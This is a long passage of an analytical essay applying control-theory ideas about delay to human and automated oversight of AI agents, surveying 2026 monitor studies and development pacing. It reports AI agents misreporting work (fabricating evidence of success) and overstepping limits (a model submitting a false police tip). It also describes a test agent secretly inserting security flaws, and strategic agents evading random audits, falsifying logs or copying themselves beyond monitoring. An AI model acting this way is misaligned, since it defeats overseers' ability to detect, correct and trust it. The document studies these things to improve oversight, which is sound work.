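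The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), blamed the generators. It said the reactors worked correctly but, as static devices, cannot replace the continuous control that generators should provide. Red Eléctrica was defending its own conduct, and the panel, which included one of its experts, found a wider range of causes. The operator's technical point is still sound, because a reactor is either connected or not, and even fast switching would have been a crude substitute for generators that adjust continuously.

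The explanations of missing voltage control and slow correction partly overlap, however. Generators that respond to voltage form a fast automatic control loop. Because there were too few of them, voltage control depended more on people switching reactors by hand, and this slower loop could not keep up. The narrow voltage margin also shortened the time available, just as a larger starting deviation shortens the time in which control is useful. According to pv magazine, operators also could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power they needed and what the generators supplied.

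The effect of connecting the remaining 42 per cent of reactor capacity a few minutes earlier is less certain than the effect of an earlier stop at Knight. The extra reactors would have lowered the voltage, but they might not have prevented the blackout, because the protection would still have been badly set and the generators unresponsive. The investigators also had trouble getting good data from several Spanish companies, and some data were still missing when they published their first report, according to Modern Power Systems.

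### Response time and growth time

The three cases differ enormously in speed, but we can compare them by dividing the time each correction took by the time in which it could still work. A ratio above 1 means the correction came too late.

For the Gripen, the table measures time from when a control surface first reached its maximum speed. The pilot lost control between 1.2 and 2.2 seconds later, after beginning the final pull but before hearing the warning. The table assumes that reacting to the warning would have taken another half second. Knight's position grew roughly in proportion to time, so stopping would have helped at any point, and the ratio depends on how much loss one considers tolerable. The table uses two thresholds, the account's own limit and a loss of $7.5 million, like the one the firm had survived in 2011.

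| Case | Time the correction took | Time available | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripen, actual warning | 2.7 seconds | 1.2 to 2.2 seconds | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| Gripen, without the deliberate delay | 1.7 seconds | 1.2 to 2.2 seconds | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| Knight, $2 million position limit | 45 minutes | 0.8 seconds | About 3,300 |
| Knight, $7.5 million loss | 45 minutes | 44 seconds | About 60 |
| Iberian grid, manual reactor switching | Longer than the time available | 81 seconds from 12:32 to separation | Above 1 |

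The Knight figures are based on the loss growing steadily. It probably grew more slowly at first, since fewer servers were running the old function, but even a tenfold error would leave both ratios well above 1.

These ratios are not evidence that delay usually causes failures, because all three cases were chosen for their late corrections. They are more useful for judging remedies. A warning one second earlier might just have brought the Gripen's ratio below 1. At Knight, staff who worked ten times as fast would still have missed both thresholds, so only an automatic limit or a stop before the market opened could have kept the loss that small. On the Iberian grid, the response would have had to be correct as well as faster, as the defence plans showed.

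A low ratio also does not guarantee stability when the correction itself adds to the deviation. The Gripen's pilot reacted within fractions of a second throughout, but each reaction made the aircraft slower to respond. Quicker or stronger stick movements would have made the problem worse.

In all three cases, people had far more time before the rapid phase than during it. Knight's staff received e-mails for 89 minutes, the grid operators had two hours of unusual voltage, and Saab's engineers had the simulator result before the aircraft flew with that software. But these early signs were weak. The e-mails were not alerts, the voltage was still within its permitted range, and the test pilot found the stall hard to reproduce. Investigators do not report how often similar signs appeared on days without a failure, so their findings cannot show how many false alarms people would have had to act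 on to prevent these failures.

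## Models that apply delay theory to oversight of AI

A supervised AI agent that edits files, sends messages or spends money is also part of a feedback loop. The overseer reads what the agent has done and stops it, corrects it or changes what it is allowed to do. Several authors have proposed analysing this loop with control theory, and a few have derived limits or guarantees for it. Some of these results seem to conflict on how much harm delay does, mainly because they are based on different definitions of failure.

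### The correspondence

| Control loop | Oversight of an AI system |
|---|---|
| Plant | The AI system and whatever it acts on |
| Controller | The overseer |
| Sensor | Logs of the system's actions |
| Sampling period | Time between audits |
| Network delay | Time in the review queue, plus time to decide and act |
| Packet loss | Actions that nobody reviews |
| Hold | Permissions that stay in force until someone changes them |
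| Gain | How sharply the overseer tightens permissions after a bad report |

Some of the earlier arithmetic also applies here. If a team reads the logs every 24 hours and needs two hours to act on them, it relies on information that is between 2 and 26 hours old. If it skips one audit, the information can be up to 50 hours old. Whether the loop is stable with data this old depends on what the AI system does in the meantime, which is not in the table.

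*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) makes the most general case for this approach. Much research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as intended, consists of observations about particular models. Perrier argues that formal control theory would make the results easier to generalise and compare. He divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to society, and considers what people can measure and adjust in each.

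Perrier's worked example is a controller that adjusts a model's weights w during training:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

This example has no delay, and its plant is the tank-like one from the hand-worked run, apart from the noise and the sign of u. If there is only one weight, the controller observes it directly, and the designer penalises squared deviations and squared corrections equally, the best gain is 0.618. By the Levin–May condition, the loop stops being stable at exactly this gain if the data are two steps old, so a controller that is optimal with fresh data can fail when the data are slightly delayed.

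*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a cybernetic control loop. Overseers monitor a task, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and then see the effects when they next monitor the task. The framework separates real-time oversight of single outputs from slower work, such as retraining a system whose performance has drifted. In this framework, people can intervene only if a warning sign reaches them early enough before the failure. The framework has no equations, so it cannot give a limit on the delay.

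The safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes managers, companies and regulators as layers of controllers, and notes that time lags affect them as they affect any control loop. Safety standards, for example, can take years to change and may fall behind the technology. A 2026 essay named after Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, applies this view to AI and identifies logs as the main sensor of a company that deploys an AI system.

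### Punishment based on old information

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, derives an explicit limit on delay. In the model, an institution punishes agents for "radical" behaviour, which benefits them if they escape punishment. The share x of radical agents changes according to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a − C p(x(t − τ))]

Here a is the net benefit of radical behaviour, C is the loss from being punished, and p is the probability of punishment. Around a threshold, p rises from near zero to near one, and k measures how sharply it rises. The institution sees the share of radical agents only after a delay of τ.

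The population is in balance at the share x* where the expected punishment cancels the benefit, so that p(x*) = a/C. A small deviation v from this balance follows

dv/dt = −b v(t − τ), with b = k a x*(1 − x*)(1 − a/C)

This is the integrator loop with a gain of b, so the balance is stable for bτ < π/2. With Itkin's example values (a = 2, C = 7, k = 10 and a threshold of 0.72), the critical delay is about 0.47 time units. Halving the sharpness k raises it to about 0.88, because an institution that responds less sharply overcorrects less. Itkin proves that when the delay passes the critical value, the population begins to oscillate with a bounded amplitude that grows gradually from zero.

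Itkin then simulated 240 agents in six loosely connected communities. At each step, every agent chooses loyal, moderate or radical behaviour, and the institution averages their activity into an alarm level. The probability of punishment depends on the alarm level τ steps earlier. Fixed-policy agents choose at random with fixed probabilities. Reactive agents have no memory and apply a simple threshold rule to the current alarm signal, which is already out of date. Learning agents use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, to estimate from past rewards and punishments which behaviour yields the highest net reward.

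The table shows the percentage of runs that Itkin classed as "runaway", out of 50 runs for each combination.

| Delay (steps) | Fixed-policy agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 80 | 18 |
| 8 | 0 | 96 | 32 |
| 14 | 0 | 96 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 | 96 | 66 |

A run counts as "runaway" if the share of radical agents exceeded 40 per cent at any point in its second half. In these runs the share swung up and down rather than growing without limit, and its average over the second half never exceeded 30 per cent. Raising the threshold to 50 per cent lowers the runaway rate for reactive agents at a delay of 20 from 96 to 64 per cent.

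Itkin concludes that reacting to old signals causes the instability and that learning partly protects against it. Learning agents were less sensitive to delay, but even without delay only about 42 per cent of their runs were stable, compared with all the runs with reactive agents. Most of the other learning runs oscillated without reaching the 40 per cent threshold.

Fixed-policy agents are immune to this oscillation by design, since they ignore the alarm and there is no feedback loop to destabilise. Itkin's institution influences agents only through their incentives, so an AI system that does not adapt to punishment cannot oscillate in this way. But an overseer who directly widens and narrows that system's permissions would still close the loop and could overcorrect.

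The simulations support the theory's prediction that delay is more dangerous when the institution reacts strongly. At a delay of 15 steps, the runaway rate for learning agents rose from 16 per cent with the institution that reacted least strongly to 64 per cent with the one that reacted most strongly. The simulation's percentages are not forecasts for real AI agents, because Itkin's learning agents distinguish only 36 situations and have three actions, and the steps do not correspond to any real unit of time.

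A companion paper, *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026), adds a classifier that sometimes mislabels what agents produce. Itkin tested every combination of seven delays and four kinds of classification error, and found that neither delay nor error made the effects of the other worse. The runaway rate was 6 per cent at delays of up to four steps and 30 per cent at eight, almost regardless of the errors. A separate measure of harm counts missed threats, wrongful punishment and the cost of enforcement. Frequent false alarms raised it by about the same amount at every delay.

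This independence is partly built into the model. The institution calculates the alarm from what agents actually do and uses the faulty labels only to set how severely it treats certain well-connected agents, so the errors hardly enter the delayed loop. An overseer whose alarm depends on faulty labels might get a different result, since measurement errors grow during the delay if the plant is unstable.

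### A guarantee that survives delay

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) reaches a much more reassuring result. In its method, an AI agent proposes several actions, including a safe default such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers, which can be smaller AI models, score each action. The more an action's scores differ from those of the safe default, the larger its penalty. The system multiplies the penalty by a caution level c, subtracts the product from the action's usefulness, and carries out the action with the highest total.

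After each action, the system learns the loss ℓ, a number from 0 (harmless) to 1, and adjusts its caution:

c(t+1) = c(t) + η(ℓ(t) − α)

Here α is the average loss that the designer will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. A harmful action raises the caution level, and a harmless one lowers it slightly. If reports of losses arrive at most D steps late, the average loss after N actions is at most

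α + ((c* − c(0))/η + D + 1) / N

where c* is a caution level high enough that the agent always chooses the safe default. If (c* − c(0))/η is 10, a delay of 20 steps raises the permitted excess after 1,000 actions from 1.1 to 3.1 percentage points. After 100,000 actions, the excess is at most 0.03 points even with the delay. Late reports allow only a fixed number of extra harmful actions, and their share of the total shrinks as the agent keeps working.

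Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 programming problems. A coding agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote three solutions to each. In about half the cases, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough solution. With a target of 5 per cent, the system accepted a flawed solution in 5.0 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent without oversight. The share of problems solved fell from 29 to 14.3 per cent. Because the researchers had planted the flaws, the system received each loss immediately and correctly. The experiment supports the basic method but does not test the theorem about delay.

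This guarantee is consistent with Itkin's oscillations, because average harm can stay low even when harm comes in bursts. Suppose an agent has one harmful action and one safe action, and takes the harmful one whenever c is below a threshold. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, each report of harm raises c by 0.285, and each harmless report lowers it by 0.015. The agent then settles into the following cycles.

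| Delay (steps) | Harmful actions in a row | Safe actions before the next harmful one | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| 20 | 22 | 418 | 5% |

With the delay, the agent takes 21 harmful actions before the first bad report affects its caution level, c. In the meantime, old reports of harmless actions have lowered c further, so one bad report doesn't raise it enough to prevent a 22nd. The remaining bad reports then arrive together and make the agent needlessly cautious for hundreds of steps. The average loss is the same as without delay, but c now swings widely.

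If someone can undo each harmful action the next morning, the burst may not matter much. But if one of the 22 actions deletes the only copy of a database, it still counts as one loss among 440 actions, the same as a bad edit that someone later reverts. Even with immediate reports, the guarantee would allow that deletion, because the system adjusts its caution only after the harm. Overman and Bayati state that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement the monitoring of individual actions.

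### When systems change faster than their safeguards

The same comparison of speeds applies to the development of AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a "control lag" with the inequality

τ_capability < τ_response

The left side is the typical time between consequential changes to deployed systems, such as a new model or access to new tools. The right side is the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate safeguard in place. If a company changes its system every six weeks and needs ten weeks to respond, each safeguard takes effect after the system it was designed for has changed.

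Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the inequality alone does not show that safeguards fail. Existing restrictions may already cover the change, or the company may postpone deployment until the response is ready. The size of the changes matters as well as their frequency. The inequality is a reason to examine a company's release process. The paper gives no measured values for either time.

### Which conclusions carry over

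Most of the earlier theorems assume more about the plant than anyone knows about an AI agent. The table shows which assumptions each conclusion needs. A strategic plant is one that can choose its actions to evade or influence its controller.

| Conclusion | Linear plant | Fixed plant | Known model | Non-strategic plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact limit on delay, such as Kτ < π/2 | Yes, at least near the balance point | Yes | Yes | Yes |
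| A critical probability of packet loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction can cancel a known delay | No | Yes, unless the changes are known | Yes | Yes |
| Late reports do not raise the long-run average loss | No | No | No | Only the reports must be truthful |
| A correction that arrives after the useful control window fails | No | No | No | No |

The last conclusion still holds because it depends only on the order of events. If an agent can publish a secret within one minute and the overseer needs ten minutes to react, the overseer cannot prevent the publication, whatever equations describe the agent. A better model of the agent could help only if the overseer could use it to predict the publication before the agent starts.

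The numerical limits do not carry over to AI oversight, and even the general rule that delay destabilises a loop has exceptions. Itkin cites work by Iijima on a class of delayed population models that remain stable at any delay, and the growing spring described earlier is stable only with old data. A safer conclusion is that delay becomes dangerous when an overseer reacts strongly and repeatedly before seeing the effects of earlier corrections.

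Perrier anticipates the objection that AI systems are too complex, nonlinear and hard to model for control theory. Perrier replies that stochastic and robust control are designed for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can give useful safety bounds. This is true if someone can say how wrong the model might be. With a long delay, controlling even the simplest unstable plant requires a very accurate estimate of its growth rate, and for a general-purpose AI agent, it isn't clear which quantity would correspond to this rate.

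Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw the stricter conclusion that controllability requires a known system and sufficient feedback, so engineers cannot design controls that reliably prevent failures if the context changes or nobody limits what the system can do. Perrier's proposal is therefore most promising for AI systems with narrow tasks and restricted permissions, which make the plant easier to describe.

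The hardest assumption to replace is that the plant is not strategic. Packet loss in a network is not strategic, but an AI system might learn which of its actions nobody reviews. If an overseer checks a random 10 per cent of actions, the chance of catching at least one of 22 harmful actions is about 90 per cent. If the system can predict which actions the overseer will check, the chance may be zero. If a single action is enough to do the damage, random checks at this rate will miss it 90 per cent of the time.

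An AI system could also interfere with the sensor. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the examples of false logs and an agent that copies itself to a computer outside the monitored system. Overman and Bayati's theorem holds for any sequence of situations, even an adversarial one, but it assumes accurate reports. Random errors that average to zero have a vanishing effect. If the reports consistently understate the loss, the actual average loss can stay above the target permanently, by as much as the understatement.

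### Tasks that can wait

Many AI tasks, unlike unstable plants, do not get worse while the agent waits. If a coding agent stops halfway through a task, its files stay as they are, and so does a document under review. The overseer can therefore pause the agent until the review is complete, much as surgeons coped with delay by moving and then waiting. Delay then slows the work but does not make the loop unstable. Overman and Bayati's guarantee relies on a formal version of this idea, the assumption that a harmless action is available in every situation.

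This reply is correct for a large share of office and programming work, so a slow overseer is not necessarily unsafe. It fails if the surroundings keep changing while the agent waits. An agent defending a computer network cannot pause the attacker, and a trading program that stops still leaves its owner with the shares it bought. Pausing also cannot recall a message the agent has already sent, or stop a copy of the agent that the overseer does not know about.

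An agent can move between these cases during one task. It may spend an hour editing a draft, which can wait indefinitely, and then send the result to 10,000 customers. An overseer therefore needs to know which steps can wait.

### Three design consequences and their costs

**Approval before irreversible acts.** If no one can undo an action, an overseer has to review it first. The agent waits during the review, so it cannot do the damage before the overseer decides. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise suggest limiting what a system can do without further authorisation, so that reviewers can focus on the decisions with the greatest potential impact.

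Review slows the work more when more actions need approval. Suppose each step takes an agent two minutes and each review takes ten. If every step needs approval, the work takes six times as long. If only one step in 20 does, it takes 25 per cent longer. One reviewer can then serve at most five agents, and adding a sixth only lengthens the queue, as adding a sensor does on a full network.

Reviewers with a long queue are also tempted to approve requests without reading them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that approval is largely a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, enough time, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Someone must also list the irreversible actions in advance. That list will have gaps, and a series of steps that each look harmless can have a combined effect that nobody can undo.

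Some processes are too fast for people to supervise directly. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which engineers control by defining strict limits beforehand and enforcing them automatically. An AI agent could similarly have a limit on its spending, a limit on the number of messages it sends, or a list of computers it may contact. A simple program outside the agent's control would enforce these limits immediately, while people would review the agent's work and adjust the limits more slowly.

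The longer the overseer's delay, the tighter the limit must be. If the overseer may need four hours to notice and stop a fault, and the owner can tolerate a loss of $2,000, the agent should be able to spend at most $500 an hour. This assumes the loss grows at a constant rate. If it doubles every hour, a loss of $125 reaches $2,000 in four hours, so much smaller deviations have to trigger the limit.

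Tight limits also block legitimate work, and people may loosen them after too many false alarms. The limits cover only the kinds of harm that someone foresaw, and a strategic agent could stay just below each limit or split an action across several accounts. A fast automatic response can be wrong, as it was on the Iberian grid.

**A safe default when the overseer's signal is missing**

If the connection to the overseer fails, most software permissions stay in force and the agent carries on under its last instructions, much as a control system with a hold rule keeps applying the last command it received. A permission could instead expire unless the overseer renews it, which resembles applying zero input after a lost command.

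Overman and Bayati's delayed controller also uses a kind of hold, because the caution level stays the same if no reports arrive. Their guarantee requires every report to arrive within D steps, so it does not cover reports that never arrive. A designer could treat an overdue report as a report of harm, which would make the agent more cautious the longer it went without reports.

This default causes unnecessary stops. Suppose a permission lasts 15 minutes and the overseer's computer tries to renew it every five minutes. If each attempt independently fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance of three failures in a row is one in a million. But a 20-minute outage stops every agent that depends on the connection, and anyone who can block the signal can stop those agents deliberately.

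Stopping some systems is dangerous. A program that controls insulin doses or guides aircraft needs a fallback that keeps the patient or the aircraft safe, such as a simpler controller or a person ready to take over. Designers have to build and test that fallback for each task, and it may work only for a limited time.

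## Measurements of whether oversight of AI arrives in time

In 2026 several groups began to measure how long an AI agent's mistakes can still be corrected and whether overseers respond in time. They mostly study coding agents and usually measure time in steps, where a step is one action, such as running a command or sending a message. Companies and regulators also have to keep up with new AI models over months or years, and some proposals would slow development to give them more time.

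### How long a mistake stays correctable

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 runs in which coding agents failed at command-line tasks. Annotators marked when each agent made the decisive error, when it passed the point of no recovery, and when trouble first became visible. The median was step 7 for the decisive error, about step 12 for the point of no recovery, and about step 16 for the first visible sign. Trouble therefore typically became visible only after the agent could no longer save the task.

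Measured run by run, the median window between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step. There was no window in 39 per cent of the runs, and in 20 per cent it lasted more than ten steps. The separate medians for the two events suggest a longer window, of about five steps.

In one run, the agent tried at step 2 to move into the folder containing the project's code. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it was committed to building a website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when a person could probably still have moved the files. The annotators called a run unrecoverable if the agent did not in fact recover, so an outside overseer may have more time than these figures suggest.

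The researchers also tested whether another model could notice the trouble earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening steps of 600 runs, half of which later failed, without knowing the outcome. It flagged only 3.7 to 8.7 per cent of the failures before the point of no recovery. An agent that ignores a requirement can look competent to a monitor that doesn't know about the requirement. Over all the excerpts, the model recognised 18.2 per cent of the runs that had already passed the point of no recovery when it knew only the task's name, and 28.8 per cent when it also knew the main requirements.

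The agent's own reports are a poor substitute for a monitor. In 26 per cent of the failed runs, the agent used fabricated evidence to claim success, and 84 per cent of this fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery. Stopping the agent at every error would also be a poor policy, because 71 per cent of the successful runs included at least one error that the agent later fixed.

These runs were failed tasks rather than dangerous actions, and the agents used models from 2025, but the figures suggest how little time a person might have to intervene. Suppose an agent takes ten seconds per step, and a person needs two minutes to read an alert, understand it and stop the agent. The agent takes 12 steps in that time. Even if the alert came at the moment of the decisive error, at most a fifth of these runs would still be recoverable.

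### The last step at which a stop still works

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, measured the timing of harmful actions. StepSafe is a monitor that reads each action an agent proposes and decides, before the action runs, whether to allow it, ask for clarification or stop it. To train and test the monitor, they labelled three points in each unsafe run: the first visible sign of the risk, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which a stop still prevents the harm.

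For example, suppose an agent has to write an internal report from customer records that only company staff may see, and also has to message an outside contractor about a delivery.

| Step | Proposed action | Label | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the customer records | None | Continue |
| 2 | Write the internal report | None | Continue |
| 3 | Start the message to the contractor, with a plan to include customer details | First visible sign | Ask |
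| 4 | Copy the customer details into the message | Violation | Stop |
| 5 | Send the message | Last preventable step | Stop |
| 6 | Report that the job is done | Too late | No credit |

Stopping the agent at step 1 or 2 would block a legitimate report. A question may be enough to correct the agent at step 3. The training method penalises asking a question at step 5 as heavily as doing nothing, and a monitor that raises the alarm at step 6 gets no credit for prevention, even if its diagnosis is accurate.

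This scoring distinguishes monitors that only recognise harm from those that recognise it early enough to prevent it. Qwen3Guard, a general filter for harmful text, flagged 43.7 per cent of the unsafe runs but only 24.4 per cent in time, so over two-fifths of its correct alarms came too late. The table gives results for several monitors as percentages. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 are general-purpose models that received the same instructions as StepSafe.

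| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0 | 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2 | 11.5 |
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| StepSafe, smaller version | 27.6 | 20.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75.6 | 51.3 |

ShieldAgent almost always acts in time because it interrupts most runs, including about two-thirds of the safe ones. StepSafe better balances acting in time against interrupting safe runs, but its larger version still interrupts a quarter of them.

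Gu and colleagues also recorded when each monitor first intervened in 1,260 unsafe runs that had at least one action before the last preventable step. The larger StepSafe model first intervened exactly at that step in 29.3 per cent of the runs and missed 10.9 per cent. The researchers count stopping at that step as a success because it prevents the harm without blocking earlier, legitimate work.

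A stop at the last preventable step leaves no room for delay. If each verdict took effect one step later, all of these stops would fail, and the share of runs not stopped in time would rise from 10.9 to 40.2 per cent. For the smaller version, a delay of two steps would raise that share to about 80 per cent. A monitor trained for such a delay could intervene earlier, but it would have less evidence and would probably interrupt more safe runs. StepSafe's results therefore apply only if the agent waits for each verdict.

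These results also depend on the labels, which one AI model wrote and another checked. Gu and colleagues found that scoring 14 monitors against these labels ranked them in almost the same order as scoring them against the benchmarks' own safe and unsafe labels. This is evidence that the deadlines are not generally too early, although individual labels could still be off by a step. The monitors also judged recordings, so no agent could react to an intervention.

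### Before the action or alongside it

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, tested interventions on coding agents while the agents worked. Their monitor, HiSentinel, also acts between an agent's proposal and its execution. It can allow the action, send it back with advice, or pause the agent until a person supplies missing information. For training, they gave a large model information about what happened after each action and used it to assess whether an intervention would have helped. They then trained a much smaller model to make the same assessment without information about later events.

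The researchers compared HiSentinel with two other methods on 50 programming tasks, of which the agent solved 15 unaided. All three methods used the same small underlying model.

| Method | When it checks | Interventions | Judged helpful | Tasks rescued | Tasks spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSentinel | Before each action | 242 | 109 | 8 | 1 |
| Untrained check | Before each action | 24 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
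| SWE-PRM | After every five steps | 284 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

With HiSentinel, the agent solved 22 tasks. The untrained check ran at the same point in the loop but rescued only one task, so checking early was not enough without good judgement. Of HiSentinel's other interventions, 106 made no difference and 27 did harm.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Reusing some of HiSentinel's earlier computations to save work changed few of its decisions in a direct comparison, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18. With a stronger agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, HiSentinel raised the number of solved tasks from 30 to 33, a difference that chance could easily explain.

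Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, also checks for some dangerous actions before they run. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the flagged action, ends the task and alerts a person.

*Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes an observer that checks the work of coding agents used by Meta's programmers at fixed intervals. The agent keeps working during each check, because the programmers expect quick responses. When the observer finds a problem, such as an endless loop or a departure from instructions, the system inserts advice into the agent's conversation at the next opportunity. In one experiment the observer checked every five steps, so a problem that began just after a check could go unseen for five steps plus the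 observer's computing time.

According to an AI judge, the agent recovered in 90.9 per cent of the runs with one intervention and in 79.1 per cent of those with several. These rates overstate the observer's effect, since some agents would have recovered without it. In a separate comparison, the observer found problems in 18.6 per cent of its checks when it gave no advice and in 15.1 per cent when it did. Over 15 days of ordinary use, programmers whose agents had the observer stepped in 4.2 per cent less often than a control group.

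Nanda and colleagues note that advice sometimes arrived after the agent had already recovered, but they do not report how late it was. Most of the problems they studied waste time or produce unwanted edits, so a late correction is still useful. The observer never holds an action back, so it would be poorly suited to an agent that can send money or delete records. The agent can also ignore the advice, which was the most common reason for failure (37 per cent) in a sample of runs that did not recover.

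### Disagreement about the right moment

All these measurements assume that someone can say when an overseer should have acted. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three trained annotators used the same written instructions to mark where a coding agent needed an intervention. Working independently on one run of 56 actions, they flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.047, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

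The three annotators had no flagged action in common. This means little by itself, because three people who flagged the same numbers of actions at random would all agree on only 0.2 actions on average. Comparing pairs is more informative. One pair shared three flags, when about one would be expected by chance, and another pair shared none, when 1.6 would be expected.

AI judges were also inconsistent. When Modgil ran the same Claude model twice with identical settings, it recommended that the agent step back and reconsider at 6 actions in one run and 13 in the other.

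Modgil concludes that a single person's labels are a poor target for training or testing a monitor. One run with three annotators can't show how large the disagreement is in general. Also, the agent in that run was fixing a software bug and eventually succeeded, so the annotators were judging when it needed help and had no harmful action to prevent.

Other questions about timing may have clearer answers. The two annotators who studied each failed command-line run agreed well on the main labels, with scores of 0.78 to 0.94 on a similar scale. But they knew how each run had ended and started from the same AI-written draft, which would tend to increase agreement. Gu and colleagues measure timing from the last preventable step because the irreversible action determines when that step occurs, whereas people can disagree about when the evidence of a risk became sufficient. Overseers may therefore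 find it easier to agree on a deadline than on the best moment to act before it.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, during an Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent false information about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026). One was a police site with a tip form. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

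Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the company's report, notes that these instructions did not forbid submitting forms. Anderson reports that in a separate incident, an Anthropic model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September and published its report on 9 October. Detection took 72 days, and public disclosure took another 11. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

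Anthropic could have prevented the submission until the form was sent, either with a check before that action or with a rule against sending forms. A daily review of the logs would have been too late to stop it but could have limited the consequences, because Anthropic could have warned the police the next morning. The harm stayed small because the police system, which was not part of Anthropic's oversight, marked the tip as spam and nobody passed it on to investigators.

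The company's records contained the warning long before anyone acted on it, as at Knight Capital. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### The missing half of the comparison

Few sources report both how fast harm develops and how long the overseer takes to respond. In the Philadelphia case, the response time is public, but the time Claude spent on the page before submitting the form is not. Nanda and colleagues give the interval between checks, but not how long the advice took to arrive or how long it would have been useful. The studies of StepSafe and of failed command-line runs come closest, since both compare a monitor's timing with a deadline, but they measure time in steps, and a step can take from a fraction of a second to several minutes.

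A model's "time horizon", a widely used measure of AI progress, is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that this is not how long an agent can safely work unattended. A model with a time horizon of eight hours might finish an eight-hour task in 20 minutes, and it could do irreversible damage in the first minute.

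Averages would not be enough even if companies published both how long mistakes stay correctable and how long overseers take to respond. Suppose half of an agent's serious mistakes stay correctable for one minute and the other half for an hour, and the overseer always needs ten minutes. The average window is about 30 minutes, three times the response time, yet the overseer is too late for half of the mistakes. A useful measurement would give the spread of both times, in seconds or minutes, separately for reversible and irreversible actions.

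### Slowing development down

In November 2026 METR, an evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. At that rate, models improve about as much during a two-week safety review as they used to in four weeks.

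METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

Legislation is much slower. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so the first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, and that occasional checks do not equip regulators to step in when an agent acts. The paper makes a legal argument and does not measure how quickly a regulator could step in.

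If overseers cannot speed up enough, the alternative is to slow the plant. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also from November 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei described two delays that the company had adopted and one that legislation could impose on all leading developers.

| Measure | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the main training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Adopted |
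| Wait before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities | 14 days | Adopted as an experiment |
| Wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next one | Perhaps 60 to 90 days | Proposed for legislation |

A stronger model can speed up the research that produces its successor, so progress can feed on itself, like a deviation in an unstable plant. The two waits address this feedback. If a company produced a new model every 90 days and made no progress while it waited, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by 16 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 67 to 100 per cent. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could continue with the older models during the wait.

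In December 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. The delay may be this short partly because smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the postponement. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, not an observed delay, so it depends on the model's assumptions.

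Amodei said the purpose was to improve security and alignment. If the estimate is right, the postponement gives overseers only two or three extra days before dangerous capabilities arrive. Any larger benefit has to come from safety work that staff do during those six weeks and would not otherwise have done.

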